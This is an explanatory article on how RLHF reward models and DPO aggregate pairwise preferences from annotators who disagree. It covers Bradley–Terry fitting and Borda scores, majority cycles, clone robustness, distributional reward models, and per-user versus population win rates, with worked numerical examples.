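# Learning from pairwise preferences when annotators rank responses differently

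## What is being learned when annotators rank responses differently?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its output. The model is first trained on a large body of writing to continue text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but does not teach it which of the many possible answers to a request people would want to read. Nobody can fully specify a good answer, but people are fairly good at recognising one. Developers therefore show people, called annotators or labelers, two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer the annotators prefer. Each judgement is called a pairwise comparison.

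Annotators often disagree, sometimes because one of them was tired or careless and sometimes because they want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that in the second case, fitting one score to everybody's answers combines conflicting preferences into a collective one, as a voting rule does, and so is more than statistical estimation. The theory of voting (social choice theory) therefore bears on how language models behave.

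### From comparisons to a trained model

The input to a language model is a *prompt*, $x$, which may be one question or a whole conversation so far. The output is a *response*, $y$. A *policy*, $\pi$, is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$, to each possible response to a prompt. It may put all its probability on one response or spread it over many.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The comparison records the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not how much better the winner was.

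We can describe what a user wants with utilities or with a ranking. A *utility* is a number for how much the user values a response. A *ranking* gives only the order of the responses, not how far apart they are in value. A user with utilities 10, 9 and 0 for three responses has the same ranking as a user with utilities 10, 1 and 0, although the middle response is nearly as good as the best one for the first user and barely better than the worst one for the second.

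To get from comparisons to a score, most methods use the *Bradley–Terry model*. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73% and a lead of 2 to 88%, but no finite lead raises it to 100%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. The formula holds exactly if all annotators share the reward $r$, each response's reward gets a new random error from a Gumbel distribution at every comparison, and the response with the higher total wins.

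The *Plackett–Luce model* extends this from pairs to several responses. The user picks a favourite from the whole list, with chances proportional to $e^{r}$, then a favourite from what remains, and so on down. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the resulting chance of a complete ranking of $K$ responses, which for the order $y_1, \dots, y_K$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

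If the three values of $e^{r}$ are 3, 2 and 1, the chance of ranking the responses in that order is $3/6 \times 2/3$, or one third. With $K=2$ the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, use the same idea to compare two sets of responses. The chance that the user's pick comes from the set $S$ rather than $S'$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over $S$ divided by the sum over both sets. If all rewards are equal, a set of three responses beats a set of one three times in four. This approach predates language models, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces it through Thurstone (1927), Bradley and Terry (1952), Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975).

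RLHF puts the Bradley–Terry formula to work in two steps, usually after developers have fine-tuned the model on example answers written by people. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI then fitted a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, by minimising

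$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser. The penalty is small (0.13) when the winner's reward is ahead by 2 and large (2.13) when it is behind by 2. When the same pair comes back with both labels, the penalties pull in opposite directions, and for that pair alone the best gap is the logarithm of the odds. A split of 55 to 45 gives a gap of $\ln(55/45)$, about 0.20. So disagreement does leave a trace in the reward, as a small gap, but a small gap is also what two responses of nearly equal quality would produce.

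The remaining step changes the policy so that it earns more reward without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they coincide. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those the annotators compared. Without further restrictions on the policy, the solution is

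$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The effect of a narrow majority on the new policy depends heavily on $\beta$. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and their reward gap is 0.20, as above, the new policy produces them 55% and 45% of the time at $\beta=1$, but 98% and 2% of the time at $\beta=0.05$. Halpern and colleagues warn that this amplification can turn errors that look minor in the reward into large errors in the policy.

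Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but does not use a separate reward model. It writes the reward in terms of the policy and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, still under the Bradley–Terry formula.

### A population with two opinions

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the response but not on the person, so it cannot represent differences between people. A *population of rankings* represents these differences with a probability distribution $D$ over users, each of whom has a complete ranking of the responses to a prompt. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls the shares of the population that hold each ranking a *profile*, a term from voting theory.

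Annotators who compare pairs do not hand over their whole ranking. With unlimited comparisons, what one would learn is the *pairwise preference matrix*, the table that gives, for every pair of responses, the share of the population that prefers the first to the second:

$$P_D(y \succ y' \mid x)=\Pr_{i\sim D}\big[\,y \succ_{i} y'\,\big].$$

If no annotator is indifferent, the share who prefer response A to response B and the share who prefer B to A add up to 100%. The matrix of these shares leaves out much of the information about how the population ranks responses, since ten responses can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways but form only 45 pairs.

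For example, users might rank three responses, where A is a long, detailed explanation, B is a short one, and C is a clumsier version of B. The 55% of users who like detail rank A over B over C. The other 45% rank B over C over A because they prefer even the clumsy short answer to the long one. Everyone prefers B to C.

In the matrix, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, because only the larger group ranks A above either of them. B beats C by 100 to 0, because both groups rank B above C.

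| Share preferring the row to the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 55% | 55% |
| **B** | 45% | – | 100% |
| **C** | 45% | 0% | – |

### Noise and heterogeneity

Suppose a developer has only the labels for A against B, and 55% of them favour A. One explanation is noise. All users are alike, A is slightly better for each of them, and each picks A with a probability of 55%. Another is heterogeneity, meaning that users consistently differ, with 55% picking A every time and 45% picking B every time. A mixture of the two is also possible. If 56.25% of users favour A, the rest favour B, and everyone mistakenly picks the other response one time in ten, 55% of the labels will still favour A. The following table gives calculations for these three populations, assuming that all mistakes and random choices are independent.

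| Population | Labels for A | Two different users agree | The same user, asked twice, agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 55% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Two firm camps | 55% | 50.5% | 100% |
| Two camps with slips | 55% | 50.5% | 82% |

Only the last column can distinguish the explanations, because agreement between different people is the same in every row. Filling in that column requires asking the same person the same question more than once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies this kind of repetition.

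Even the full matrix is not enough to distinguish disagreement between users from randomness within each user. It does rule out Bradley–Terry noise around one shared reward. Under that model, if A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, then B and C must have equal rewards and should split evenly, but B beats C unanimously. However, identical users would produce exactly the matrix above if each drew a new ranking for every comparison, with a 55% chance of A over B over C and a 45% chance of B over C over A.

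Ordinary preference data mostly lack the repeated questions. In the InstructGPT project, a single contractor labeled most comparisons because a second label costs money. Where OpenAI measured agreement between its training labelers, it was about 73%, the rate two-way choices would give if opinion on every pair split roughly 84 to 16. That figure is compatible with any row of the table. Halpern and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each annotator makes only one comparison, so a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one that splits evenly into two strongly opposed halves.

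The usual procedure, fitting a single Bradley–Terry model, by default treats differences between users as noise around an agreed ranking. Some work tries to remove this noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, are noisy (125,334 of 321,600). Such an estimate requires some notion of the correct label. A factual question, such as the one about South Africa's president, usually has a correct label, but a choice between a long explanation and a short one may not. In that case, filtering out noise can remove a minority's taste.

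A milder correction gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward difference. Liu and colleagues review several such models. They can represent careful and careless annotators, but everyone still shares one underlying order. In the example, if that order is A over B over C, a user with positive reliability tends to prefer A, and negative reliability reverses the order to C over B over A, which no user holds. No reliability value produces B over C over A, the order held by 45% of users.

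*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes the two sources of disagreement as label noise and preference ambiguity. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that RLHF assumes people have preferences about the responses and that the annotation task captures them. Some labels may come from people who had no view until asked. These labels would be a third source of disagreement, since they are neither errors about a preference nor evidence of a different one.

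If the 55% is noise, A is the better response for everyone, and the developer can become as sure of that as they like by collecting more labels. If it is heterogeneity, more labels only make the estimate of the 55% more precise. Nearly half of users would still prefer B, and they would not be mistaken about their own preference.

### Whose preference?

The claim that "the model produces what humans prefer" is therefore underspecified. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a reward learned by pooling comparisons from many evaluators depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and on the loss function, so it is not a neutral measure of human preference. The comparisons also come from a particular group of people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its labelers were mostly English speakers living in the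 United States or Southeast Asia, that they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, and that the prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers.

Even when the population is fixed, as in the example, the claim remains open. These users prefer A to B by a majority and B to C unanimously, so how well B does depends on which response it is compared with. A wins a majority against either rival, but 45% of the users rank it last, while nobody ranks B last. Whether that should count against A depends on whether the goal is to serve the average user, each group separately, or the users who fare worst. A guarantee about "human preference" therefore has to specify whose preferences it covers, which alternative the response is compared with, and how the preferences are averaged.

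## What does a single reward model learn from people who disagree?

In the example population, 55% of users prefer the detailed response A to both short responses, B and the clumsier C. A reward model trained on these users' comparisons can still give B the highest reward, even with perfect data and training, because of how the Bradley–Terry loss adds up the comparisons.

### Why fitted rewards follow the Borda score

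Suppose a developer compares every pair of responses to one prompt equally often, and collects so many labels that their shares match the pairwise preference matrix. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any reward, independently of the others. Up to a constant factor, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_{y\neq y'}P(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives one equation per response:

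$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'\neq y}P(y\succ y').$$

Dividing the right-hand side by the number of responses compared with $y$ gives the *Borda score* of $y$, which is its average win rate against those responses. Dividing the left-hand side by the same number gives the average win rate that the fitted model predicts. The model therefore matches each response's average win rate, but it may not match the win rate against a particular response.

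The rewards have the same order as the Borda scores. To show this, we can add ½ to both sides, as if each response were also compared with itself. The left-hand side becomes $S(r(y))$, where the sum in $S(t)=\sum_{y'}\sigma(t-r(y'))$ now runs over all responses. $S$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$, so a response with a higher reward always has a higher Borda score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Their version of the loss includes a small penalty on large rewards, because otherwise the reward of a response that loses every comparison would fall without limit. The penalty changes the size of the rewards but not their order.

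*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to DPO. With enough data, the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ ranks responses in the same order as their Borda scores. DPO therefore raises the probability of the Borda winner by the largest factor, though a response that was much more probable under the reference model may remain the most probable.

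These results describe an ideal case. A real reward model is a neural network that shares its parameters across responses, and a given response may appear in only one comparison in its training data. Fully minimizing the loss would produce the Borda order, but actual training may not reach it.

### A majority or a consensus?

A wins 55% of its comparisons against both B and C, so its Borda score is 0.55. B wins 45% of the time against A and always against C, so its score is the average, 0.725. C scores 0.225. Solving the equations above with A's reward fixed at 0 gives B a reward of 0.53 and C a reward of −0.99.

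| Comparison | Users who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model scores B above A, even though most annotators prefer A to B. If the reference model produces the three responses equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the tuned policy produces B 99.5% of the time.

Ranking B above A may be a mistake. A is the *Condorcet winner*, the response that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. B leads because of C, and it seems odd that a response nobody would choose over B should affect whether A or B ranks higher.

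On the other hand, everyone ranks B first or second, while 45% of users rank A last. B's average rank is 1.55 and A's is 1.9. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. A defender of the rule could add that C does provide information. Users who like detail rank A directly above B, whereas the others prefer even C, a clumsy short response, to A, which suggests that the others care more about the choice between A and B.

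A weakness of this defence is that the number of responses between A and B depends on which responses the developer put in the pool. Rankings alone don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another, so they cannot be used to determine which response benefits users more on average.

Users can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the users who like detail falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's score falls. Once a little over 35% of the whole population does this, B's score drops below 0.55 and A gets the highest reward.

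A developer doesn't have to use the Borda rule. The pairwise matrix also contains enough information to apply Copeland's rule, which scores each response by its majority wins minus its majority losses. Copeland's rule would choose A here, as would the Nash policy. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs losses that correspond to different voting rules, so choosing a loss is partly choosing how to count votes. A developer can also keep the existing loss and change its weights. According to Dong, Yu and Poupart's *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that suitable weights can make the fit respect both majorities and unanimous preferences.

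Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Xiao and others that RLHF already respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair. But the "majority" is then one person's vote, and another person might have voted the other way.

### The result depends on which pairs people compare

If the developer removes C, only the 55 to 45 split between A and B remains, and A gets a reward 0.20 higher than B's. If C stays but nobody compares it with B, A leads both B and C by 0.20. According to the fitted equations, B overtakes A once B and C are compared more than one eighth as often as each of the other two pairs, or in more than one of every 17 comparisons overall.

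More often, developers draw both responses from a common source instead of choosing pairs one by one. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a response's Borda score as the chance that it beats another response drawn at random from a given distribution. In the example, B gets the highest reward whenever C makes up more than a tenth of that distribution, regardless of how A and B divide the rest.

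Shirali and colleagues give an example in which an even smaller change matters. Two types of user are equally common. One type assigns rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. If the first two responses are equally common in the data, raising the third response's share from 2% to 4% makes DPO prefer the first response instead of the second. Collecting more data of the same kind would not prevent this change, because it occurs even with infinitely many labels.

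Shirali and colleagues find a similar effect in survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues treated the answers as competing responses and estimated the rewards that Republicans, Democrats and everyone else attached to them. When all four answers were equally likely to appear as the alternative in a comparison, the third had the highest Borda score, although none of the three groups ranked it first. Shifting a fifth of the weight among the alternatives gave a different answer the highest score. The respondents never compared pairs of answers, so this is a simulation based on real opinions, not a test of a trained reward model.

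If every user had the same underlying reward and followed the Bradley–Terry model, the composition of the data would matter less, because the Borda order would match the reward order regardless of which responses appeared most often in comparisons. When users differ, the developer's choice of which responses to sample can change the Borda order.

### Near-duplicate responses

Annotators usually compare responses written by language models, which often produce several that are nearly the same. Suppose the pool contains A, C and nine versions of B so similar that users are indifferent between them, and the developer compares all pairs equally often. A still wins 55% of the time against each of the other ten responses. Each version of B wins 45% against A, 100% against C and 50% against each of the other eight versions, for an average of 54.5%. A now gets the highest reward, even though users'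 preferences haven't changed.

Voting theorists call such near-identical options clones, and they value voting rules under which adding clones does not change the winner. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to reward models. They measure the distance between responses, for example by using embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text's content. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the existing rewards by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the new response almost the same reward as its neighbour. They require this only when the labels match the true preference shares, without sampling noise. They prove that the standard fit, with the usual penalty on large rewards, fails this requirement.

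Their repair gives each response $y$ a weight $w(y)$, equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the pool. The new loss is

$$-\sum_{y\neq y'}w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In their illustration, responses are points in a square with sides of length 1. Three responses sit at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-clone of the last one at (0.9,1) gives the two neighbours weights of 0.025 and 0.395, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The newcomer takes most of its weight from the response it resembles. Since users' opinions of the two are also nearly the same, the fitted rewards barely move.

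Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward until the researchers added clones, and then descriptions that mentioned art did. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards with and without the clones.

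This shows that clones can change a learned reward, but not how often they do so in practice. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their theory assumes many comparisons for every pair, whereas a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses first.

The proof also assumes that users value nearby responses almost equally. This may not hold when changing one digit makes a correct answer wrong but barely changes its embedding. The weights also do not resolve the dispute between A and B. If B and C are treated as near-clones and each gets a quarter of the weight, B still gets the highest reward because C has more than a tenth. The method deliberately spreads the rivals evenly over the space of responses, whereas the standard fit uses whatever distribution the data contain.

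### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

Some disagreements leave no winner for a reward model to find. Imagine three equal groups of users and three responses, one formal, one friendly and one funny. The groups rank them as follows:

- formal, friendly, funny
- friendly, funny, formal
- funny, formal, friendly

Two thirds of users prefer formal to friendly, two thirds prefer friendly to funny, and two thirds prefer funny to formal. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

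Dong and colleagues use the same shares to show that no reward can reproduce them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share of two thirds requires a reward gap of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The formal response would need a reward 0.69 higher than the friendly one, the friendly one 0.69 higher than the funny one, and the funny one 0.69 higher than the formal one. These gaps add up to 2.08, but the differences between any three numbers, taken in a circle, add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, as it would for an indifferent population.

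Dong and colleagues then ask how this problem interacts with what the reward model can perceive. A reward model first turns the prompt and response into features, $\phi(x,y)$, and then turns the features into a reward. If two responses have the same features, they must get the same reward. The researchers compare the model's loss with the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows every pairwise share, and split the difference exactly into two parts:

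$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^{*}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde P_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $P$ is the true share for a pair, $\tilde P_\phi$ is the average share over all pairs that the model represents identically, and $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost comes from preferences that show up in the features but that no single reward can fit, such as the circle above.

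Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more circular preferences. Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost, and as the features become finer, one bound falls and the other rises. In their tests on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations, adding features lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

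In the circle example, the agreement cost and the embedding loss add up to 0.057 per comparison whether or not the features distinguish the formal response from the funny one. If they don't, every average share is 50%, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057. The theory therefore does not quite support the conclusion that a reward model's features can be too detailed.

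More generally, if finer features only add information, an unrestricted reward doesn't have to use it, so its lowest possible loss cannot increase. The intermediate minimum in the experiments must have another source, such as restrictions on the reward, features that do more than add information, or imperfect fitting. The decomposition does show that better features can only reveal the error caused by circular majorities, not remove it.

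### Predicting a spread of rewards

An obvious response is to stop giving each response a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name *distributional preference learning* (DPL). In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$ for the utility of each response, and treats the utilities as independent draws from normal distributions. The chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is then

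$$P(y\succ y')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced utility values. The spread is meant to represent disagreement, so it should not disappear as the data grow.

This extra freedom is enough to fit the example population. A can have a mean of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 100, while B and C have means of 0 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.2. The formula then predicts that A beats B 55.0% of the time and C 55.4% of the time, and that B beats C over 99.9% of the time. A has the highest mean, but its bad outcomes are far worse than B's. The developer now has to choose between A and B explicitly, by deciding how much to penalise a wide spread.

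To test DPL, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A model trained without the annotators' instructions has to fit two conflicting standards. In the original data, however, the instruction could be inferred from the prompt, because people had written most of the prompts in the harmlessness part to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models based on the language model Llama-2-7B.

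The main test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which its ranking matched the human annotators'. The "cautious" versions of DPL scored a response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution instead of its mean.

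| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

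DPL alone raised the jailbreak rate. Using DPL and scoring responses cautiously lowered it, with nine fewer failures than the standard model across 187 pairs in the mean-and-spread version and 22 fewer in the ten-value version. DPL also detected the mixture of standards in the combined data. In the mean-and-spread version, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the combined data.

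The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can detect two conflicting instructions without explicit information about them. It is weaker evidence about people with different tastes, because the researchers created the conflict and a language model supplied half the labels. They also scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot with the new rewards.

Later work found that the predicted spread is hard to determine. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. This rescaling does not change which response is best at a given percentile, but it makes the size of a spread meaningless on its own. The problem is worse for two responses that annotators compare only with each other, because the model has to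 fit two means and two standard deviations to a single number, the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other.

Fang and colleagues also ask whether each individual response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Under the normal model, two such "anchors" are always enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of that quality. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the chances of exceeding them are 84% and 50%, then the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.

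In their tests, models with a mean and a spread but no anchors performed about as well as ordinary Bradley–Terry models. Anchors often helped, but not on every benchmark. After training on MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per comparison, a 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7% on the benchmark RewardBench, while a version with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model scored slightly higher, 59.3% to 58.2%.

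The anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The Bradley–Terry baseline did not have these labels, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information in them rather than from modeling disagreement better. The anchors also bring back the original difficulty, because someone has to decide whose idea of quality the thresholds represent.

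## How is a win rate against an opponent defined when every user has their own ranking?

A developer can score each response with a reward model and then compare policies. Alternatively, each user can judge one policy's response against another's, and the developer combines these judgements only at the end.

### One user at a time

Suppose a policy $\pi$ competes with an *opponent* $\pi'$. The opponent could be an older version of the model, a competitor's model, or a policy that always gives the same response. Each produces one response to the prompt $x$. The *per-user win rate* is the probability that a given user $i$ prefers the policy's response, or that the two responses are identical:

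$$w_i(\pi,\pi'\mid x)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\,y\succcurlyeq_i y'\,\big].$$

Averaging over the population gives the *population win rate*:

$$W_D(\pi,\pi'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim D}\big[w_i(\pi,\pi'\mid x)\big]=\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi'(y'\mid x)\,P_D(y\succcurlyeq y'\mid x).$$

Here $P_D(y\succcurlyeq y'\mid x)$ is the pair's entry in the pairwise preference matrix, or 1 if the two responses are the same. Both definitions follow Cai and Zheng. The matrix is enough to calculate a population win rate, as the last expression shows, but not the per-user win rates.

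In the example population, suppose a developer replaces a policy that always gives B with one that always gives A. The new policy's per-user win rate is 100% for users who like detail and 0% for everyone else, and its population win rate is 55%. With the identical users described earlier, who draw a new ranking for every comparison, the per-user and population win rates are all 55%.

For users whose choices are partly random, Cai and Zheng give each type of user a separate Plackett–Luce model. With one response on each side, the per-user win rate becomes

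$$w_i(\pi,\pi'\mid x)=\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi'(y'\mid x)\,\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i(x,y')\big),$$

where the reward $r_i$ now depends on the user. If the users who like detail give A a reward 2 higher than B's, and the others do the reverse, "always A" has per-user win rates of 88% and 12% against "always B". The population win rate is then 54%.

Now suppose the policy chooses between A and B by a fair coin toss, and its opponent is a copy of it. If identical responses count as half a win, every user has a win rate of 50%. The average is only five points lower than for "always A" against "always B", but no user has a win rate below 50%.

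A win rate depends as much on the opponent as on the policy. Every policy has a 50% win rate against a copy of itself for every user, even "always A", although 45% of users rank A last. A win rate measures whether users would want to switch from the opponent to the policy, and a user can be indifferent between two policies that both serve them badly.

### Other ways to summarise the same users

The average is one of several ways to summarize the per-user win rates. The following table shows three of them for the example population, again counting identical responses as half a win.

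| Policy and opponent | Users who like detail (55%) | Other users (45%) | Average | Minimum | Share of users above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, against always B | 100% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 55% |
| Coin toss, against always B | 75% | 25% | 52.5% | 25% | 55% |
| Coin toss, against its copy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always B, against always C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average win rate across users is the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers the policy's response to the opponent's in one comparison. High win rates for some users can offset win rates of zero for others.

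A high minimum means that every user does well, however unusual their taste. This standard is hard to meet because, in a population of millions, somebody will probably prefer the opponent every time, which brings the minimum down to zero.

The share of users with a win rate above 50% counts each user as one vote for or against the policy, regardless of how often the policy wins with that user. If 60% of users have a win rate of 51% and the rest have 0%, a majority favours the policy, but the population win rate is about 31%.

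A subgroup average measures the win rate within one group, such as how often users over 55 prefer the policy's response. How informative it is depends on how users are grouped. If a taste for detail is equally common at every age, "always A" beats "always B" by 55% to 45% in each age group, and the averages don't show that the same 45% of each group prefer B every time. Bounds on subgroup win rates have the same limitation.

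In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) score a response for each user as twice the probability that the user prefers it to their own favourite response. The favourite itself scores 1, because it ties with its copy. They then multiply the users' expected scores instead of averaging them, and this product is called *Nash social welfare*. If any user's expected score is zero, the product is zero.

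In the example, a policy that produces A with probability $p$ and B otherwise has an expected score of $p$ with users who like detail and $1-p$ with the others. The best policy depends on how these scores are summarised. The average score is highest when $p$ is 1, and the minimum is highest when $p$ is 0.5. For 100 users in the same proportions, the product of the scores is $p^{55}(1-p)^{45}$, which is highest when $p$ is 0.55, the share of users who like detail.

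When users have fixed rankings, measuring responses against each user's own favourite doesn't distinguish a second choice from a last choice. Both score zero because neither ever beats the favourite. For users who like detail, B therefore scores the same as C, even though everyone prefers B to C.

### What a bound against every opponent leaves open

A policy's win rate against one opponent may be a poor guide to its win rate against another, so theoretical guarantees usually give a lower bound $c$ on the population win rate that holds against every opponent. A policy's *worst-opponent win rate* is its lowest population win rate against any opponent.

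The guarantee fixes an opponent before averaging over users, so different users can lose against different opponents. The three equal groups with circular preferences (formal over friendly over funny, and its two rotations) are an example. Suppose a policy produces the three responses equally often, and identical responses count as half a win.

| Opponent | Users who rank formal first | Users who rank friendly first | Users who rank funny first | Average |
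|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always formal | 17% | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| Always friendly | 50% | 17% | 83% | 50% |
| Always funny | 83% | 50% | 17% | 50% |

The policy reaches 50% on average against all three responses, and therefore against any mixture of them. But each group's win rate falls to 17% against the response it likes best. In general,

$$\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim D}\big[w_i(\pi,\pi')\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim D}\Big[\min_{\pi'}\,w_i(\pi,\pi')\Big].$$

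The left-hand side is 50% here and the right-hand side is 17%. A bound on the left-hand side doesn't guarantee anything for a particular user, or show whether different users lose against different opponents. In the main example, "Always A" has an average win rate of 55% against both B and C, and the same 45% of users lose both times.

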